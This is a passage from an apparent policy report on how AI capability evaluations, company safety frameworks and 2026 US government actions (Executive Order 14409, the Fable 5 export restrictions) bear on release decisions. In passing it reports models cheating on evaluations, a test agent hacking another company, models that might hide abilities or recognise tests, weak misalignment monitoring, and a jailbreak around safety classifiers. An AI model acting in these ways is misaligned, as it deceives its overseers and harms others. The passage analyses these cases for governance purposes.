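Suppose a statute restricted any model with a METR time horizon above 24 hours. It would have allowed GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual scoring but restricted it under either of the other two ways of treating its cheating. The statute would have to specify both the scoring rule and the set of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to its expanded set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Under this statute, such a correction could change which models a company was allowed to release.

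A legislature would also struggle to keep the named test up to date. METR called its expanded set nearly saturated within about a month of introducing it, and few legislatures could amend a statute that quickly. New questions also become more expensive, because fewer people can write ones that challenge the best models. Esposito and Zhang assume that this cost rises ever more steeply with difficulty, so a government that promised to keep its test current would face rising costs.

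Publishing an evaluation's questions would let developers train on them. Axios reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified benchmarking process. Classification could keep the questions out of training data, but it would prevent outside researchers from checking whether the test was valid, and a developer that failed might have trouble contesting the result.

### Expiry dates and retesting triggers

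A law could make each result expire after a fixed period. This rule would be easy to enforce and would make the developer responsible for producing new evidence. But choosing the period requires a guess about how fast AI will progress, and experts have recently guessed too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra thought the forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

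Short expiry periods would also require many testers. One of METR's time-horizon evaluations involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR has skipped some releases because of limited capacity. If results were valid for only three months, every model in use would need four evaluations a year. And a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies when a result expires.

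The tests could expire too. For example, a regulator might have to replace any test on which several models score above 90%. Replacing such tests would deal with saturation, but an expiry date for results would not, because a developer could renew its result by passing the same outdated test. The FRONTIER Act has a provision on obsolete methods.

Retesting triggers depend on events instead of dates. A new version, new tools, a much larger token budget or a newly published elicitation method could each require another test. So could a set increase in training compute, although that trigger would miss gains from better methods. The rule would have to treat each version separately. According to Epoch AI, some early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 used a version that was about as good at hacking. People then applied the results to the much stronger April version.

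Triggers work well for changes that the developer makes, but a developer may not know what outsiders have discovered. A regulator could catch some of these discoveries by running a small set of hard tasks every month with the best public methods, and ordering a full evaluation if the score rose by a set amount. This would be affordable in cybersecurity, where AISI's runs cost about $10 on average. These tests would miss methods that attackers keep secret, and the regulator would have to replace the tasks as models became able to solve them.

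### Thresholds defined by outcome

A statute could describe the outcome the legislature fears, instead of naming a test, and leave the choice of tests to a regulator, who can change them faster than a legislature can. OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity also describes an outcome, so the company could look beyond ExploitBench for better evidence without rewriting the threshold.

But people can disagree about whether the outcome has occurred. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model line reaches this threshold when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI research by AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.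 Cotra thinks it already has. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times is compatible with either view, and people could also disagree about which earlier period to use for comparison.

Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator applying an outcome threshold would need legal access to such evidence and a rule for cases where it remains ambiguous.

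## What happened when AI companies tied their own decisions to test results

Companies have applied capability thresholds to their own models since 2023, so their safety frameworks are the longest record of what happens when a decision depends on an evaluation. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Each company writes its own thresholds, chooses the tests, judges the results and can revise the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them from that year.

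### Doubt as the trigger

Anthropic's policy originally sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025, all its models had ASL-2 protections, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and defending their weights against opportunistic theft. That month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which is meant to hold up against sophisticated non-state attackers, although the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed it.

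The policy allowed this because it required the higher level if a model reached the threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet established that the model was sufficiently far below it. Testers' inability to rule out that Opus 4 could help someone build a weapon was therefore enough. They did have some grounds for concern. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Anthropic did rule out the need for protections above ASL-3.

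The new safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the computers holding the model's weights. Because weights are very large files, a thief would take longer to copy them and be easier to catch. The classifiers used some extra computing power and occasionally blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might relax the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

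OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same for gpt-5-thinking the following month. In February 2026, it extended the approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, and in August it applied the approach to GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level.

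| Date | Model | Threshold in question | What the company said at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, weapons | Not yet determined |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | High, biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | No definitive evidence, but could not rule it out |
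| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Could not rule it out |

The companies released all five models with stronger safeguards. Harder tests settled the question for Astra within a month. Opus 4 may have been a false alarm. Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant uplift from models of that generation, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, describes the same practice. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when the company could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Some tests can help rule out a capability, but a high score on them does not establish that the model has reached the threshold. The final decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

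A rule triggered by doubt about whether a model has a dangerous capability avoids some arguments about what the tests have proved. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", while the company's announcement said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Lawyers could have argued about which statement counted under a law that required proof of the capability, but both lead to the same safeguards under a rule triggered by doubt. People could still argue about how much doubt is enough. OpenAI had judged the previous Codex model very capable in cybersecurity but below High, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*.

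In these cases, the company could also be cautious without giving up much, because it kept the weights and could add classifiers, monitoring or limits on access. OpenAI was publishing the weights of gpt-oss, so it did not have that option and needed its tests to rule out dangerous capabilities.

Safeguards triggered by doubt about a model's risk also tend to stay in place. By early 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of its quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that any new model posed a low risk. If every new model gets the stronger safeguards anyway, those tests no longer affect the decision. Safety then depends on whether the safeguards work, and Anthropic later disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A regulator who checked only that the capability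 result had triggered the right safeguards would have missed the gap.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would stop if it could not build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

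Anthropic now divides its measures into those it will take whatever its competitors do and those it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. It now recommends, rather than promises, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights. The company also removed a threshold for AI that could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Reaching that threshold would have obliged the company to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that it does not regard as binding.

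Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, starting with the tests. It had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected, and wrote that the science of evaluation could not provide "dispositive answers". It gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity", where the quick tests could no longer support a strong argument that risks were low, but could not support a strong argument that they were high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its own uncertainty made the case for action weak.

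The other reasons concerned cost and competition. Anthropic had managed ASL-3 alone at reasonable expense, but thought the higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Governments had also moved slowly. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

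Ambiguous test results alone cannot explain why Anthropic dropped the pause. Its old policy was to apply the higher standard when results were ambiguous, as it did with Opus 4 in 2025. That used some computing power and wrongly blocked a few questions. At the next level, the same rule could have required safeguards that Anthropic did not know how to build, and therefore a pause, which might have lost the company its place among the leading AI developers.

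High costs also change how a company interprets its own results. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because of the expense that would follow. That incentive would be at least as strong if the law banned the release of models that crossed a threshold. A legislature that let developers judge whether their own models had crossed it should expect fewer precautionary findings than the table above might suggest.

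Critics objected mainly to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause. Williams and Freund think this makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, since a report that admits to high risk would cause less of an outcry than a broken promise. They also worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adopting the new reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments by any lab worthless. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized a separate compliance framework that Anthropic published, saying it was weaker than the main policy and contained nothing binding on models used inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended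 both the policy and the framework as necessary for flexibility.

The old promise was weaker than many people had assumed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund say they are less worried than others about losing the pause, partly because of this footnote and partly because they already thought the company was unlikely to pause. They also came to see the whole revision more favourably. They think dropping a commitment openly is better than keeping it and then using the footnote, which would tempt the company to argue that its own model added little to the overall risk. They still describe the new arrangement as Anthropic "grading its own homework", because the company sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact.

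Anthropic revised the policy before reaching its higher levels, so nobody found out whether a test result would have made the company stop. Both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some training later in 2026, but after incidents. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it would slow development after an AI agent it was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) also links both companies' slowdowns to a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved.

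### What METR made of Anthropic's risk reports

The Risk Reports gave outsiders a full argument to examine, whereas before they had mostly test scores. METR reviewed a pilot version in October 2025. That version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". In its 186-page August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

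A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend. To assess this risk, Anthropic had to consider what its models were inclined to do as well as what they could do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It then argues that the harm from known misalignment is low, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm.

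METR published its assessment in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

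A regulator who recorded only the rating would have seen that Anthropic and METR, an independent reviewer, agreed, but not METR's reasons for agreeing. The main reason weakens as models improve, and it would no longer hold if a later model were clearly capable of catastrophic harm, even if that model behaved no worse than its predecessors. It also depends on the capability tests having missed nothing important. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes.

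Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. For an assessment published in November, METR had extensive non-public data, this time to examine whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

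In a February report, Anthropic called the catastrophic risk from its models automating research very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

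*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private reports on how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

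The public statement fairly described Anthropic's best guess but left out its uncertainty. With Opus 4, similar uncertainty had been enough to trigger stronger protections. A law that refers to a threshold like this one therefore has to say whether a model crosses it when the developer's central estimate is past the threshold, or when the developer can no longer rule out that the model is past it. On the August figures, the model crosses the threshold under one of these rules but not the other.

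### How precise the frameworks are, and who checks them

Anthropic's framework is one of the more detailed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%.

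| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The last row matters most for a legal condition on release, because it covers how much risk a company will accept and how it turns that into measurable thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Companies could improve their governance by copying one another, but their risk analysis would still be poor even if they combined the best practices of every company. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

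Some thresholds are more exact than the scores might suggest. OpenAI's framework, for instance, measures a model's help to novices in biology against the tools available in 2021, so that the standard doesn't shift as AI becomes part of ordinary research. Most trials compare a new model with today's internet, so they measure something slightly different from what OpenAI's threshold specifies.

The frameworks are vaguest about what happens after a threshold is crossed. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and do not say who makes the final decision. Several measure their own risk against that of competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company has kept its promises. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique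 of OpenAI's July 2025 decision, argues that the company's standard for High security is so vague that outsiders basically cannot disprove a claim to have met it.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies do, and the scoring involved judgment. A company might act carefully despite a vague policy or ignore a precise one. Still, a regulator can only enforce what is written. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better for managing risk inside a company than for holding it to account. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has called for mandatory national rules with independent assessment, arguing that frontier labs "largely set their own rules" (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

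Mandatory rules would put pressures on the tests that are largely missing from this record. OpenAI found that Astra was Critical because it chose to test the model further. A developer that expected such a finding to block its release would have good reason to stop at the first inconclusive result. It could also give outside testers little time, leave the elicitation to people with no incentive to succeed, and challenge in court any decision that rested on holistic judgment. But a regulator could demand the evidence that companies now redact, and could bring in testers the developer had not chosen. Experience with voluntary frameworks can't show which of these effects would be larger. The US government came closer to a real test of mandatory rules in June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

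## US government restrictions on AI models in 2026

In June 2026, the US government set up a voluntary system for testing how well frontier models can hack. Ten days later, it used export-control law to restrict two models that Anthropic had already released. The restriction did not depend on the new tests, which officials still had weeks to design.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government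 access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days, about as long as the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. The benchmark determines which models the system covers, and mistakes in that decision are fairly tolerable. If the NSA wrongly flags a harmless model, its developer can still decline to take part. Missing a dangerous model is a bigger problem. The benchmark measures only hacking, so it would not identify a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review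 might be too short to find the risks.

The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer applies only to what the order's section on frontier models authorises, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers. Before the export controls, Just Security argued that courts would immediately stop a compulsory permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. The Commerce Department soon cited a statute, but not one that people had expected to govern AI releases.

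### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic considers the model better than any other, and better than all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's classifiers block dangerous cybersecurity requests, along with many that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error.

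In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards. No tester found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

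Then the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that it now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times (2026) reported from a copy seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

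Commerce lifted the restriction in stages. On 26 June, it let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, according to its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

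As with capability tests, thousands of hours of failed attempts did not prove that nobody would find a bypass. Anthropic had said at launch that making any model fully resistant was probably impossible. A government that approves models on the assumption that their safeguards cannot be bypassed should therefore expect to reverse those approvals often.

### The government's stated reasons

Lutnick's letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. The export regulation he cited describes this kind of danger, but he gave no facts to support the warning. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The regulation also concerns users from a defined set of countries, whereas the order covered foreign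 nationals from every country.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave a more specific account, which Rozenshtein describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass. He said the administration imposed the controls reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks thought the bypass was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities.

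In Congress in July, a Democratic representative asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks" of the model spreading, not on a phone call. When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to.

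The government has named the danger it feared and the body responsible for assessing it, but has not published an assessment. A month earlier, in a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress had asked the Commerce Department for the factual basis of its finding and an explanation of the technical evaluation.

Commerce could act on so little public evidence partly because it used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence from that moment on. Commerce does not have to consult the public first or show that the model crossed a capability threshold. Legal experts disagree about whether this instrument fits AI. Rozenshtein thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework, but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. *Harvard Law Review* was more sceptical. A user in another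 country receives replies to prompts but not the model's weights or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### Anthropic's comparison and CAISI's tests

Most of the public technical record comes from Anthropic, which was losing business every day the models stayed offline. Its main evidence is a comparison with less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, and to none of the abilities that set Mythos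 5 apart.

If the comparison is accurate, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Availability elsewhere is the right thing to measure, because withdrawing one model achieves little if attackers can use eight others. But the comparison does not show what else attackers could have obtained from Fable 5 with the same bypass. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as previously known, so some of the models may have learned about them in training, as OpenAI suspected when GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on old browser flaws. A stronger test would have used the bypass to see whether Fable 5 could find previously unknown flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, and a positive result would have given the government a good case.

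Others outside the government supported Anthropic. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, cites a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and considered the requests normal for people defending software. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On the technical question, the researcher's opinion is stronger evidence than the letter because she had examined the findings.

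Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That would be awkward for Commerce, since Kessler named CAISI as the assessor. But only Anthropic's summary is available, and it includes no success rates or account of how hard the testers tried. CAISI could also consider the safeguards extraordinarily strong overall and still regard one bypass as serious. Published results would help, but on 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter, Hsiao wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities.

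One report about safeguards thus led to a binding restriction on two models, although the government had published no comparison with other models and there was no agreed scale for how serious a bypass is. Acting under uncertainty was not necessarily a mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI had both done so, applying stronger safeguards to models because they could not rule out a dangerous capability. Those models stayed in use, however, while Commerce's restriction made Fable 5 unavailable to the public for nearly three weeks. It also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws, even though the report concerned Fable 5's safeguards.

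Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every frontier developer would essentially halt new model releases. This is right if any narrow bypass is enough to justify restricting a model, because no developer can prevent every bypass. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. Either officials knew something worse about this bypass than is publicly known, or they held Anthropic to a stricter standard than its competitors. Rozenshtein notes that the company was already in court with the Pentagon over a separate blacklisting, which makes the second explanation plausible. A published standard would have made it easier to tell which explanation was true.

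### A proposed severity scale

Anthropic responded by proposing a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An early version from July rates each jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) by combining scores on four criteria. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
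|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

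The total gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for instance, a narrow technique exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, assessors stop scoring and rate the bypass CJS-0.

That last rule would probably have decided the Fable 5 case. If Anthropic's evidence was right, the bypass added no capability and would rate CJS-0, however easy it was to find or use. It would rate far higher on Sacks's account. Using the scale, the two sides would at least have known which fact they disagreed about, and CAISI could have checked that fact by giving the same tasks to other models.

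The scale measures capability gain against the tools available at the time, a weakness that matters more for law than for a company deciding what to fix first. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. That makes sense for one old vulnerability. But if all developers' models became good at serious hacking at the same time, a bypass that unlocked serious hacking could also score zero, since competitors' models would offer the same capability. Stelling and colleagues found a similar problem in company safety frameworks that measure risk against competitors. A regulator could avoid this problem by fixing the baseline at a certain date, as OpenAI does when it measures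 help to novices in biology against the tools of 2021.

The draft also does not specify which severity level would justify government action. Anthropic promises to start deploying fixes immediately for the most severe class of bypass, but a regulator would also need to decide when a developer may keep the model online while it works on a fix. Someone would also have to be chosen to score each bypass. Anthropic would have rated this one as harmless, and Amazon, which reported it, is both a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power.

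### GPT-5.6

OpenAI delayed the open launch of its next model without being ordered to. On 26 June, the day Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5, it released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and that the government asked it to start small. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch.

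Accounts differ on how much control officials had. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was taking part, while Fortune (2026) reported that the government had approved the partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI attributed the delay to the government's request and did not cite a test result.

The Center for American Progress argues that these events amount to licensing in practice. They were not legally licensing, because OpenAI could have refused the request and launched anyway. But OpenAI had just seen Commerce shut off a competitor's models, and Kessler later said that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. A developer that expects such a response has much less choice than the word "voluntary" implies. The center accepts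 that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the lack of public rules, disclosure and review.

The GPT-5.6 case provides even less evidence about the reliability of evaluations than the Fable 5 case. The government looked at the model, asked for a delay and dropped its objection twelve days later. The public doesn't know whether officials found a dangerous capability, ruled one out, became satisfied with the safeguards, or just finished their review, so nobody can use the case to estimate how often such reviews make mistakes.

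### The unpublished framework

The White House completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline, according to an official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It decided not to publish the framework, although the order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold. An official told Axios that the White House would not share a document with everyone merely because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

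Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that staff presented the framework to invited companies on 4 August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so even those that attended have been relying largely on memory. According to Axios' report from the week of the meeting, models are to be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. The final version has no process for companies to report incidents publicly. It was unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners.

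The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies for it on 1 September. The group says in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the framework covers only models whose developers keep the code private. Two weeks after the lawsuit, the government released 132 pages, but they revealed very little, as Marcus explains in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). At the end of October, the White House cyber office withheld all 30 of its remaining records, citing national security, according to Reed in *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the office did this despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. As of early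 November, the framework remained unpublished.

One problem with the order is that the NSA helps to develop the benchmark and the NSA's director also decides which models it covers. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

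An outside assessor could rerun a sample of the tests and check whether the threshold makes sense, which would be valuable when nobody else can see the tests or the threshold. But the Defense Department would choose the assessors, and the NSA is part of that department, so the assessors would be more independent of developers than of the agency they were checking. The NSA still has a good claim to a central role, because few organisations know as much about what makes a cyberattack succeed.

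### Should the tests be secret?

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private, but there are reasonable arguments for secrecy. It keeps developers from training on the benchmark's tasks. If the tasks were published, hostile states might also learn which attacks worry US defenders most. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

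These arguments for secrecy are strong for the test tasks, weaker for the threshold that determines which models are covered, and weakest for the framework's procedures. An attacker learns little from knowing which office reviews a model, how long the review takes or how a developer can object. But a developer needs to know whether its next model is likely to be covered, and companies that were not at the August meeting have less information about this. Critics told Nolan (2026) that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), Stan reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Secrecy may also defeat the framework's purpose, since companies may not volunteer for a review if they don't know what it involves.

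Secrecy also makes the tests harder to trust, because outside researchers cannot look for the kinds of faults they have found in public evaluations. Without revealing any tasks, the NSA could publish how often the benchmark correctly classifies models with known abilities, and its rules on computing budgets, refusals and cheating. Assessors with security clearances could check the tasks.

A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has little basis for challenging the assessment. Officials share assessments and the threshold only "as appropriate", and the order creates no right that a company could enforce in court. Only Congress could give developers a dependable right to see the evidence and appeal. Recent bills, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, are early attempts to create a statutory process.

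## How current laws and bills use evaluation results

The EU's AI Act and two bills in Congress use evaluations to inform officials, to hold a company to its own policy or to justify an emergency order. None of the three sets a score that a model must reach before its developer can release it. In other cases, the developer still decides on release. Under Executive Order 14409, for example, a benchmark only determines which models the government may examine early. State measures such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are mainly about transparency.

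### The EU AI Act

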